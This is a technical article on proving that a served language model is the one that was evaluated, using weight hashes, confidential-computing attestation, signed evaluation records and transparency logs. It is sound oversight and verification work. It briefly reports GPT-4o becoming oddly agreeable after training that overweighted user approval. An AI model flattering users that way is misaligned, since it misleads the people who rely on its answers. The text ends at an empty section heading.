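# Confirming that a deployed language model is the one that was evaluated: hashing weights inside confidential GPU servers and matching them to a signed evaluation record

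## What the check claims and the parts it is built from

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training sets these numbers, and the lab saves them as checkpoint files. Most people never see those files, but send text to a company's server and get back an answer with a model name attached. Separately, the lab or an outside evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities or for how reliably it refuses harmful requests, and publishes the results. Anyone who reads the results and then uses the service is assuming that the service runs the model that was tested. Confidential computing, a family of processor features that keep a machine's owner from reading or altering the software on it, offers a way to check that assumption while keeping the weights secret.

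Suppose a lab has trained a model with 70 billion parameters, a parameter being one weight. At two bytes each, the checkpoint files come to 140 GB. An evaluator tests the model and signs a document with the results. The lab then rents a server from a cloud operator and sells access to the model. Before typing anything private or relying on an answer, a user would like to know that this sentence is true: *the server answering me loaded the weights that evaluation record E describes.*

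The check's claim covers only the weights, which are one part of a deployed system. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) divides a deployed agent into the model and its tokenizer, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieval setup, the software dependencies and the code that processes the output. Its identity test passes only if all of these match what the operator declared.

### Two links

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same hash or to recover the file from its hash. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models on confidential servers, explains its own system with the example of 140 GB of weights reduced to a 32-byte commitment. The model hash is the single hash that stands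 for all the model's files.

A signer computes a digital signature from a document using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that document. An evaluation record is a signed document that gives the hash of the model the evaluator tested, the test method, and the results.

Write H for the hash function, T for the weights the evaluator tested and S for the weights the server loaded. The user's sentence then comes apart into two links:

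- The evaluation link: the results in E came from testing T, and H(T) equals h, the model hash printed in E.
- The server link: the server answering the user loaded S, and H(S) equals h.

If both hold, S and T are the same weights.

Either link can fail while the other holds. Suppose the evaluator tests the model through an interface that the lab runs, and the lab then supplies the hash of a different checkpoint for the record. If the server loads that different checkpoint, the hashes match, but the user reads results for a model that isn't being served. The evaluation link has failed even though the server link holds. The server link fails if the evaluator does everything right but the cloud server loads a compressed copy of the model. The record is then accurate, but it describes a different model from the one being served.

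Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, divide safety claims about hosted models in nearly the same way. They separate the claim that a configuration showed some property under evaluation from the claim that people who reach the service by its public name get that configuration. They call a safety claim "unbound" when nobody can trace the name back to the configuration. An unbound claim may be correct about some system, but later readers can't tell which one.

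### How the tested model and the served model come apart

The most obvious reason for a provider to swap models is to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what a provider might run instead of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy, a fine-tuned variant, or a model from another family. Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 would cut the lab's 140 GB of weights to about 70 GB and reduce the hardware bill. Users could easily miss the resulting changes in the answers, and statistical tests on the answers often miss them too. A provider may also swap models without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by routing requests to another version when one is overloaded.

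Companies rarely disclose quantisation. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked at seven companies that host other developers' models in *Silent Updates* and found that only one, Together AI, stated the numerical precision of each model it served. Together AI ran the open model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while Groq offered the same weights without disclosing the precision.

A provider may also train a model further after it has been evaluated. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users noticed that it had become oddly agreeable. OpenAI traced this to training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval and reversed the change within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis observe that because the name stayed GPT-4o throughout, researchers who had tested the model the week before could not tell whether their findings still held. Sometimes the provider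 intends a single name to refer to successive versions. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months under the identifier "deepseek-chat".

A lab can also deploy the wrong model by mistake, for example by copying the wrong folder when it has a dozen near-identical checkpoints on disk. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025), which describes a prototype for running evaluations inside secure hardware, lists protection against accidentally deploying the wrong version among the benefits. The model hash changes in all these cases, whether the cause was fraud, cost-cutting or a mistake, and whether or not the difference matters to anyone.

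Two public cases in which the released model differed from the one tested came to light in April 2025. The first involved OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI, announced a record score for a preview of the model. The announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), now carries a notice that the o3 OpenAI later released is not the version the foundation tested. The preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. Different weights cannot explain the whole drop, because the preview also had more computing per question than the released product offers. But OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, fine-tuned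 for chat and product use.

The other case involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes on pairs of answers. Meta entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement reproduced in Willison (2025), and LMArena thought Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena said it would add the publicly released version to its rankings.

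These two cases would have needed different remedies. Anyone could download the released Llama weights, so a model hash printed next to the leaderboard score would have exposed the mismatch without any special hardware. The weights of o3 are secret, so its users would also have needed the server link.

In September 2026, OpenAI revised several published scores for GPT-6 Astra, changing the model's stated hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%. A spokesperson said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the test harness and the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), which relays reporting by Fortune. The revisions don't show that users got a different model from the one OpenAI tested, but they do show that a score means little unless it is tied to a specific checkpoint.

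Outsiders can confirm very little of the two links today. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, and one, Anthropic, named the exact snapshot it had evaluated. Even so, some of Anthropic's dangerous-capability figures were the highest across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model it served was the one in its safety document. For GPT-5, OpenAI's safety document covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI does not state in the document which snapshot produced the results.

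The labels that providers attach to their answers do not show whether the weights have changed. One of OpenAI's older interfaces returns a code, the system fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis sent fixed requests to six OpenAI model names over two months in spring 2026 and collected 69,600 of these codes. The most stable name, a dated snapshot, returned 37 different codes. Because the code also reflects serving software and hardware, it can change when the weights do not, and a code that changes this often cannot show that the weights stayed the same.

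Abraham and Bucknall write that the closest thing to a working mechanism is at Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each deployment by a hash of its content. They say evaluators who record the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-identical to the one they evaluated. That seems slightly overstated. Replicate shows that a service can publish stable hashes at scale, but users must still trust the host's claim that its machine loaded the hashed bytes.

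### Evidence the operator cannot forge

A hash reported by the server is not proof by itself, because whoever controls the server can make it output any 32 bytes. The server link therefore needs confirmation from a component inside the machine that the operator does not control.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's operator and can prove what software started in it. Early versions protected a single process and had too little memory for language models. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential VM.

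When a confidential VM starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it and records the hash, which is called a measurement. On request, the processor puts its measurements into an attestation report (Intel calls its version a quote) and signs it with a key rooted in the chip. A program elsewhere can check that the signature traces back to the chip maker and compare each measurement with its expected value, called the reference value.

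The measurement describes the machine at launch, but the server reads its 140 GB of weights from storage after launch. A genuine report from a correctly started server can therefore contain no information about the model. Much of the engineering exists to deal with this problem. Tinfoil puts the expected hash inside the measured software, along with code that refuses any data that does not match it. A binding is any technical link that makes the attestation report depend on the model hash.

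The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards, has a common vocabulary for such arrangements. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines five roles that matter here. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party decides what to do based on the verifier's result. An endorser, usually a manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence. A reference value provider supplies the values that the verifier compares with the evidence.

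In the example, the confidential VM is the attester, the chip maker is the endorser and the user is the relying party. The verifier may be a program on the user's laptop, since one party can hold several roles. The lab, or whoever publishes the server software, supplies the expected measurement of that software as a reference value, and the evaluator supplies the model hash as another by signing the evaluation record. The cloud operator owns the machine but has no role, because the arrangement is designed so that nobody has to take the operator's word.

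### A hash identifies a model without describing it

If the check succeeds, the user learns that the server loaded weights with hash h, but the hash alone reveals almost nothing about the model. In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble raised this objection to the attestation hardware of their day, which signed hashes of a computer's startup software. They argued that the party asking for the evidence cares about properties, such as whether the machine keeps one program from reading another's data, and hardly ever about the exact configuration. They also thought it difficult, if not impossible, to work out such properties from a configuration automatically.

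This problem is worse when the software is secret. A verifier can build an open program from its source code, compute the hash and read what the program does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that with closed software, a verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE" and must trust the supplier of the reference value for everything else. Weights are harder still, because even someone who has all 140 GB has to run the model to find out whether it will help with a cyberattack.

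Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a third party examine a configuration and sign a "property certificate" stating that configuration S₀ provides property P. The attestation hardware shows that the machine is in S₀ and the certificate connects S₀ to P, so the person asking learns that the machine provides P. An evaluation record has the same construction, with the model hash in place of S₀ and test results in place of P. The check needs a signed record to connect the hash to those results. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted to hide the configuration from the person asking, because they feared that large vendors would use attestation to shut out Linux and other rivals, whereas here the hash can be public. An evaluation record also supports a weaker claim than their certificate, which asserts that the property holds; the record supports only the claim that particular tests on these weights gave particular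 results.

### Who trusts whom, and what each wants to hide

| Party | What it has to trust | What it wants to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | The chip maker, to keep the cloud operator away from the weights; the evaluator, to report fairly | The weights |
| Evaluator | The lab's word about which files it tested, unless it can hash them itself or test inside a TEE | Its test questions, so that the lab cannot train on them |
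| Cloud operator | Nobody, for the purposes of the check | Its other customers' data |
| Chip maker | Its own manufacturing and handling of keys | The private keys behind its signatures |
| User | The chip maker, the evaluator and the verifier program | Prompts and answers |

The model hash lets a user check that the deployed weights match the evaluated ones by comparing two hashes, without seeing the weights themselves. The lab can share the hash with everyone because 32 bytes reveal nothing useful about 140 GB of weights.

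The user's row deliberately leaves out the lab. A user worried about substitution has at least as much reason to doubt the lab as the cloud operator, because the lab pays for the hardware, chooses the checkpoint and usually writes the server software. Accounts of confidential computing tend to focus instead on the cloud operator as the adversary, which is right for a lab worried about theft. The relying party ordinarily trusts whoever supplies the reference values, but Imamura drops that assumption and treats the software's developer as someone who may present forged or stale values. Here, if the lab supplies h, a match shows only that the server's hash is the one the lab gave. So h has to come from the evaluator, and people outside the lab need to be able to inspect the software that computes the hash on the server.

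## Choosing what to hash

The lab and the evaluator have to agree on which bytes the hash h covers before the evaluator can put it in an evaluation record. If h covers too little, a server can pass the check and still behave differently from the tested model. If it covers too much, even fixing a typo in a prompt changes h, and the record soon stops matching any deployed system.

### The files and settings behind an answer

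A checkpoint is a folder of files. In the running example, nearly all of the 140 GB is in shards, large files that each hold part of the weights. The folder also holds small files that the model needs to run properly. The architecture configuration gives the number and size of the model's layers and the longest text it accepts. The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input. The chat template adds the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies.

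The rest usually comes from outside the folder. An operator may load an adapter, a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning, which the inference engine (the program that runs the model) combines with the main ones. The operator may also have the engine quantise the weights. The operator writes the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, and sets the sampling defaults, which control how randomly the model picks each word. Many operators add safety classifiers, smaller models that screen prompts and answers.

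The model hash suits files that stay fixed after evaluation. The hardware's measurement of software already covers programs that start with the confidential VM. The server can compute a separate configuration hash over a short file of settings that the operator expects to change.

| Item | Where to record it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weight shards | Model hash | The evaluator's results are about these numbers |
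| Architecture configuration | Model hash | The same weights behave differently under another configuration |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Model hash | The lab ships them with the weights, and test results depend on them |
| Adapters | Model hash | A small adapter can change behaviour a great deal |
| Quantisation settings | Model hash if the files are already quantised; configuration hash if the engine quantises while loading | In the second case the files do not change |
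| System prompt | Configuration hash | Operators edit it often and may want to hide it |
| Sampling defaults | Configuration hash | Users can often override them on each request |
| Inference engine | Software measurement | Outsiders can inspect and rebuild an open program |
| Safety classifiers | A model hash of their own, with the code that calls them in the software measurement | The operator can replace them without touching the main model |

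Hashing only the weight shards would be simpler, but it would miss real substitutions. For example, Tinfoil notes that a provider might shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, without telling users. The configuration file can set this limit, so Tinfoil's hash covers configuration files along with the weights. But many engines accept start-up options that override the folder's template or context length, so the software measurement or the configuration hash has to include the start-up command.

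Published designs differ on adapters. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that runs language models over several parties' private data inside Intel TDX and computes a single hash over the base weights and adapter together. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for proving how a model was trained, tested or used, and hashes the model, tokenizer, training settings and adapter separately. Separate hashes let a verifier recognise the same base model under different adapters. But if a record has no adapter entry, readers can't tell whether the evaluator tested without an adapter or forgot to list it. A lab that serves one model is better off with the single hash.

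A separate configuration hash for the system prompt lets a user see when the weights match the evaluation record but the prompt does not. There is a decent case for including the prompt in the model hash instead, since a prompt can change a model's behaviour about as much as some fine-tuning does. But every prompt edit would then change the hash, and the server would no longer match its evaluation record even though its weights had not changed. Duddu and He's design is similar to using separate hashes, since the signed statement for each answer covers the model's hash and the system prompt as separate inputs. They also separately attest the two extra models that check answers for leaks and rewrite them, which is a precedent for giving safety classifiers their own hashes.

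A secret system prompt may be only a few sentences long, so anyone who suspects a particular wording can hash it and compare the result with the operator's hash. Secret weights don't have this problem, because nobody can guess 140 GB of them. The operator can stop anyone from checking guesses this way by mixing a long random value, called a salt, into the prompt before hashing and keeping the salt secret.

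### One hash over everything

The simplest method is to join all the files in an agreed order and run SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 32-byte output, on the combined data. Anyone can understand the result and check it with ordinary tools.

A single hash of the whole model scales badly, though. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one, so a server with 48 processor cores can use only one of them. Changing one line of the configuration means hashing all 140 GB again, and a person who needs only the tokenizer has to download everything to check it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes similar problems with signing a model as one block. It overstates the problem when it says that checking such a signature requires loading the whole model into memory, because a program can feed a file through a hash function in small pieces.

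### A signed list of hashes

Hashing each file separately solves most of this, since the cores can work in parallel and a changed file affects only its own hash. But signing each file separately would be a mistake because, as Red Hat points out, users could then mix and match signed files. A server might combine this month's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

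A manifest, which lists every file's path and hash and carries one signature over the whole list, closes that gap. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has standardised this as OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. The format can treat weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as one unit (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher need not alter or repackage the model. In Red Hat's demonstration with a small IBM model, the user signs the folder and then deletes `config.json`, and verification fails although the weights are intact.

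NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One signed entry, a version of Llama 3.1, is 131 GB, so the format already works at the size of the running example. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't include any test results.

A manifest with thirty entries still has to be turned into a single model hash. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends putting the manifest into a canonical form, meaning one fixed way of writing it down. The publisher can then compute a root hash that other documents can use to refer to the model. The paper also suggests that model-sharing sites could reject files added to a model but not listed in its manifest. A server should reject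 them too, because a checkpoint folder can contain Python code that some engines run while loading the model.

### A hash tree

With per-file hashes, a server loading a model must read a whole shard before it can trust any of it. Red Hat reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, recommends shards of around 20 GB. CoSAI suggests hashing portions of files for extremely large models, and a hash tree extends this idea much further.

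Linux has a built-in component for this, dm-verity, which checks a read-only disk against a hash tree. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, a program builds the tree by dividing the disk into blocks, usually 4,096 bytes each, and hashing every block. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the program can pack 128 hashes into each new block. It then hashes the new blocks and repeats the process until only one block is left.

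For the lab's 140 GB, the division gives 140,000,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million data blocks. Each level above has one block for every 128 blocks below it, rounded up:

| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| 1 | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| 2 | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| 3 | 17 | 70 KB |
| 4 (top) | 1 | 4 KB |

The model hash is the 32-byte hash of the hash tree's top block together with a salt. The tree adds about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the model's size, and Tinfoil measured the same percentage on real models.

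If someone changes one weight, the hash of its data block changes. That hash is stored in one of the 267,029 blocks at level 1, so that block's hash changes too, and so does the hash of one block at each level up to the top. Five hashes change, and the fifth is the model hash. Anyone who has the old tree can compute the new model hash by hashing five blocks, about 20 KB of data, instead of 140 GB.

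The same short path lets a server check any block as it comes off the disk, without reading the rest of the model. The tree's main advantage for serving is that the confidential VM can enforce h on every read. A manifest is easier for people to use because a mismatch identifies the file that differs, whereas a wrong root shows only that something in 140 GB differs.

A lab can have both the manifest's hash and the tree's root, since an evaluator who holds the files can compute them from the same copy and print them side by side. Chantasantitam and colleagues do something similar for training data. Their software computes two kinds of hash over one dataset inside a TEE and attests them together.

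### How long hashing takes

Chantasantitam and colleagues timed SHA-256 inside an Intel TDX confidential VM. Hashing Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model, took about 27 seconds, or 0.55 GB per second. At that rate, hashing the lab's 140 GB model would take a little over four minutes. Duddu and He, using the same type of processor, needed 58 to 65 seconds for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If those models use two bytes per parameter, hashing the lab's model at their speed would take eight to ten minutes.

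Hashing a model in pieces, in parallel, can make signing much faster on a machine with many cores. In an early benchmark by Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, signing a 14 GB model on a machine with 48 virtual cores took 12.2 seconds in the older mode and 2.1 seconds when the program hashed 1 GB pieces in parallel. At the same rates, a 140 GB model would take about two minutes in the older mode and about twenty seconds in parallel, provided the disk can keep up. Sigstore ran the benchmark only once, and the parallel version saved almost no time on a machine with two virtual cores.

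Hashing happens when a server loads the model, so the time it takes matters little if the server then runs for days. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, hashing took nearly two thirds of the time when the model answered a single question, but only 11% over a session of 50 questions.

### Why equal models can have unequal hashes

A hash depends on the exact bytes it is computed from, and the same weights can be stored as different bytes. They can be split into seven 20 GB shards or twenty-eight 5 GB shards. They can be saved in safetensors, a format that stores plain arrays of numbers after a short header, or in pickle, Python's general-purpose format. If a single hash is computed over all the shards in sequence, reading them in a different order also changes the result.

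Metadata can also change the hash when the weights are identical. Archives record each file's modification time, so two archives of the same files can have different hashes. Download tools may leave behind a hidden version-control folder, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) skips such paths by default. In a dm-verity tree, the root also depends on the salt and block size, so identical disks have different roots if their salts differ.

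All of these differences cause false alarms rather than false matches, so they can't trick a user into accepting the wrong model. But if harmless repackaging often changes the hash, people learn to ignore mismatches, and an operator who did swap the model can blame the mismatch on repackaging.

The usual remedy is canonical packaging, a published recipe that turns the same input files into the same bytes on any machine. COCOON, a network of confidential GPU servers, has a script that downloads a stated version of a model from Hugging Face. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* describes how the script packs the files into an archive in sorted order with normalised timestamps, then computes a dm-verity hash. The resulting label combines the model's name, version and hash. Tinfoil's tool also downloads an exact version, checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums, normalises the folder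 structure and writes a read-only disk image. Tinfoil built the image for a 183 GB model in just over four minutes, so the running example would take about three.

This packaging makes file order, timestamps and salts consistent. It doesn't remove differences in sharding or format between input files, so both tools start from one exact published version. A lab with secret weights similarly needs to choose one release layout internally and keep to it. Anyone can rerun the recipe on public weights, but rerunning it on secret weights requires the files, so the evaluator should do this where it has access.

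A lab can also hash the arrays of numbers inside the files, so that sharding and format no longer matter. Sigstore's library allows for this in principle but so far supports only whole files and pieces of files. *Sentry* (2025) tests hashing a model layer by layer. Copying all the layers into one continuous block of memory before hashing required extra memory equal to the size of the model, which would be another 140 GB here. Building a separate tree for each layer avoided that copy but added considerable time for ResNet152, an image model with many layers. Hashing arrays also leaves out the tokenizer and chat template, so a lab would still need file hashes for those.

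### Quantised and converted copies

Even with canonical packaging, a quantised copy's hash won't match the original's. Converting the weights from 16 bits to 8 changes nearly every byte, and the new hash is no closer to h than an unrelated model's would be. CoSAI therefore tells producers to sign every derived model separately, whether it comes from fine-tuning, distillation or quantisation.

If a lab plans to serve the 8-bit copy, the simplest solution is to evaluate that copy, because it is the one users will get. This becomes harder when a lab serves several versions on different hardware or settles on the format only days before launch.

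The evaluator can also test both versions, perhaps running all the tests on the original and fewer on the copy, and list each hash with its own results. Readers can then see how much the conversion changed the results on the tests that the evaluator repeated.

Alternatively, the lab can prove the conversion by running it inside a TEE that signs the hashes of the input and output files together. This shows that a known program made the served files from the tested ones, but not that the test results carry over, because rounding the weights can change the model's answers. The proof should be enough if the conversion only changes the file format and preserves every number. If the conversion quantises the weights, the evaluator should also test the quantised copy, especially if the original only narrowly passed a safety test.

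The model hash can also fail to detect quantisation, because some engines can quantise weights while loading them. The server reads the original 140 GB and every block matches h, but the engine rounds the weights to 8 bits as it loads them into GPU memory. The evaluation record therefore has to include the precision at which the evaluator ran the model, and the server's configuration hash has to cover the same setting.

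## Writing and signing the evaluation record

Once the lab and the evaluator agree on what h covers, the evaluator can tie its test results to that hash. A record for the lab's 70-billion-parameter model might look like this, with invented names and results and shortened hashes:

```
Record           EV-2026-118
Model            Example-70B, release 3
Model hash       4be1...c07a  (dm-verity root, SHA-256)
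Manifest hash    91d3...5e20
Configuration    a7f0...22b9  (system prompt, 16-bit weights, sampling)
Suite            Cyber Misuse Requests, version 2.3
Prompt-set hash  d80c...417f  (400 prompts, unpublished, salted)
Elicitation      10 jailbreak templates, 5 attempts per prompt, no tools
Result           harmful help on 12 of 400 prompts: 3.0%
                 (95% interval: 1.7% to 5.2%)
Weights access   evaluator hashed the files and ran them itself
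Test dates       2-6 November 2026
Expires          9 May 2027
Evaluator        Example Evaluations Ltd
Signed           9 November 2026, key EE-2026-2
```

The prompt-set hash commits the evaluator to particular questions without revealing them. In a dispute, the evaluator can give an auditor the questions and the salt, and the auditor can hash them and compare the result with the hash in the record.

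Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a behaviour, for example through jailbreak prompts, repeated attempts or tools. Results are hard to interpret without knowing what elicitation was used. OpenAI's o3 preview, for instance, scored higher on ARC-AGI when it used more compute.

If the evaluator drew its 400 prompts at random from a larger pool, the interval gives the range of failure rates across that pool that are consistent with the result. It doesn't account for differences between test harnesses.

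The record has an expiry date because its test results become a worse guide to risk as people find new jailbreaks and connect models to new tools, even though the weights that hash to h never change.

### What a signature shows

CoSAI has a category for signed claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", and gives a benchmark score as an example. The reader first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature.

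If the lab signs the record, a valid signature shows that someone with the lab's key signed this exact text. It does not show that the lab ran the test, or ran it on weights with hash h. The lab could invent the 3.0%, or take it from another checkpoint, and the signature would still be valid. Imamura makes a similar point about earlier schemes for certifying properties, where the credential proves that a third party signed it but not that anyone inspected anything.

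Signing is still an improvement on model cards, the descriptions that publishers attach to their models. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that readers must take these at face value because nothing prevents a publisher from lying. A signature doesn't prevent lying either, but a lab that signs a false record can't easily deny having made the claim. CoSAI relies partly on this as a deterrent, since readers who discover a false claim can stop trusting the signer. The deterrent is weaker when the weights are secret, because few people can repeat the test.

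### Lab, evaluator or both

The lab knows best which checkpoint it handed over and which one it plans to serve. It also gains most from a good result, so its signature alone gives little assurance to a user who doubts the lab. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the same conflict of interest at a funding agency that scores proposals with a language model. If the agency maintains the list of approved hashes, it is checking itself, so Bicakci would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to maintain it.

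An outside evaluator's signature makes the result more independent of the lab's interests, though less so when the lab pays for the work. The evaluator can vouch for the result, but it can vouch for the hash only if it had the model's files. If it tested the model through the lab's interface and signs a record containing a hash that the lab supplied, readers may wrongly assume that it checked the hash.

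When the evaluator has only interface access, separate signed statements from the lab and the evaluator are better than one jointly signed document. The lab states that the weights behind the test interface had hash h from 2 to 6 November. The evaluator states that it ran the suite against that interface on those dates and found a 3.0% failure rate. Each party signs only what it knows, and if the hash is wrong, readers can see whose statement was false. Readers still have to trust the lab about which weights were behind the interface, unless the evaluator gets the weight files or the test runs inside a TEE that signs the hash and the result together.

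### Formats that could carry the record

in-toto is an open-source framework for signed claims about software. An in-toto statement has three parts: one or more subjects, each identified by a hash; a predicate type, which gives the kind of claim; and the predicate, which is the claim itself. OpenSSF's model signatures already use this layout, so an evaluation record could identify the model in the same way.

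The framework includes a predicate for test results. The fields that in-toto defines for it cover only part of the example record:

| Part of the example record | Where it would go |
|---|---|
| Model hash | Subject of the statement |
| Configuration hash, prompt-set hash | `configuration` |
| Link to a full report | `url` |
| Pass or fail | `result`, with lists of passed, warned and failed tests |
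| Score and interval, elicitation settings, expiry | No field |
| Signature | The envelope around the statement |

The predicate suits software tests, which usually either pass or fail. To record a 3.0% failure rate with it, the evaluator would have to pick a threshold and report a pass, or put the number in a linked document. A format from SLSA, a framework for securing how software is built, is a better pattern for thresholds. It records the verifier, the time and the hash of the policy the verifier applied, so readers can see what "passed" means.

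The obvious remedy is a new predicate type for AI evaluations, and in-toto invites proposals for new types. Google (2025) announced plans to work through CoSAI on tamper-proof metadata that includes evaluation results. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer, but the chain has no evaluation record. The proposal was one person's draft and expired in October 2026.

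The model's own signature should probably not cover its evaluation records. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues this for signed claims in general, because people keep adding them after release. If the signature covered a file listing those claims, each addition would invalidate it. This applies well to evaluations, because an outsider may test a model months after its launch. Anyone who needs a particular record can refuse any model that lacks it.

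According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Sigstore makes signing easier by tying short-lived keys to identities that people already have and recording the signatures in a transparency log. An evaluator could sign under its work account instead of keeping a key secure for years. *Verifiable Evaluation*, from insidellms, documents an open-source tool that packages an evaluation run's output files into a statement signed this way. The signature covers whatever files the run produced, so anyone relying on it must trust the person who ran the tool.

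*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), the IETF's SCITT standard, describes a service for publishing signed statements. The service checks a statement against a registration policy, adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt. Each statement names its issuer and its subject, so a reader could look up everything registered about model hash h. An issuer can register the hash of a sensitive document instead of the document itself, so an evaluator could log a confidential report without revealing it.

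SCITT services can accept any kind of content, so the standard does not define what an evaluation record must contain. A service's registration policy can partly make up for this. For example, policies on Microsoft's SCITT service can enforce a format and restrict who may submit. A regulator could therefore set up its log to reject records that lack elicitation settings, but this check would not show whether the recorded settings were accurate.

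### Logs, keys and withdrawn records

A transparency log usually arranges its entries in a hash tree like the one used for the model's files. The operator signs the root, and a receipt contains the few hashes needed to recompute that root from one entry. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, a log of eight entries needs three hashes. A log of a million records would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Anyone who kept an old root can ask for proof that the new tree only adds entries to the old one. An evaluator therefore can't replace a bad result with a better one without being detected. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they received.

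Logs also help expose stolen keys. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the documentation for Sigstore's model-signing library, advises signers to watch the log for uses of their identity that they don't recognise.

Evaluators should replace their keys regularly, but old records have to remain checkable. The usual solution is to accept a signature if the log shows that it was made while the key was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can verify a model's signature at any time, even after the short-lived certificate has expired. If a thief takes a key, readers can keep the records logged before the theft and reject later ones. To do this, they need to know when the theft happened, but the standard by Birkholz and colleagues does not cover how to revoke compromised keys.

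Suppose in January 2027 the evaluator discovers a new jailbreak that works on 40% of its prompts, or finds that the lab had trained the model on those prompts. It can't delete record EV-2026-118, because the log is append-only. Under SCITT, it should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject, which supersedes the old one. Other evaluators can also register conflicting statements.

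However, the old record's signature and receipt are still valid, and anyone can check both offline. A lab that keeps sending users the old record will pass the check unless the users' software looks for a newer one. The old record eventually expires, but in the example it would still look valid for four months after being withdrawn. The evaluator could shorten this period by signing a brief note each week confirming that the record has not been withdrawn, and client software could require a recent note. A withdrawn record would then stop passing within about a week, though the evaluator would have another process to keep running.

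### Publishing only the good results

A lab can run many tests and publish only the results it likes, and every published record may still be accurate. Imamura describes the same problem for audits inside TEEs. A result shows only what one audit found under one configuration, and other audits may have failed.

A lab can get a passing result for a model that falls short of the required standard by repeating the same test. Suppose a customer accepts models that fail on at most 2% of prompts, or 8 in 400, and the lab's model fails on 3% in the long run. A test with 400 randomly drawn prompts has about a 15% chance of producing 8 failures or fewer. If the lab pays for ten such tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

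Imamura replies that relying parties should prescribe the audits they require instead of accepting whatever results a developer presents. A customer or regulator would name the suite, its version, the elicitation settings and the threshold, so that the developer can't choose an easy test. Bicakci also suggests signing the approved configuration and logging it when the policy takes effect, so that nobody can rewrite the requirement afterwards.

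Even if the policy prescribes the test, a lab could run it ten times and report only the best result. To expose this, the policy could require the evaluator to log each planned run before starting it, with the model hash and the prompt-set hash. Anyone could then see which planned runs have no reported result. The log would cover only official runs, so a lab could still test checkpoints in private and submit the one that does best. Keeping the prompts unpublished makes private testing less useful, which is another reason to publish only their hash.

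Most users can't prescribe tests themselves, so they depend on a regulator, a large customer or the maker of their client software to set a sensible list. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that relying parties reject statements without a receipt from a log they trust, but a lab can still withhold a bad result from the log.

### What the law requires

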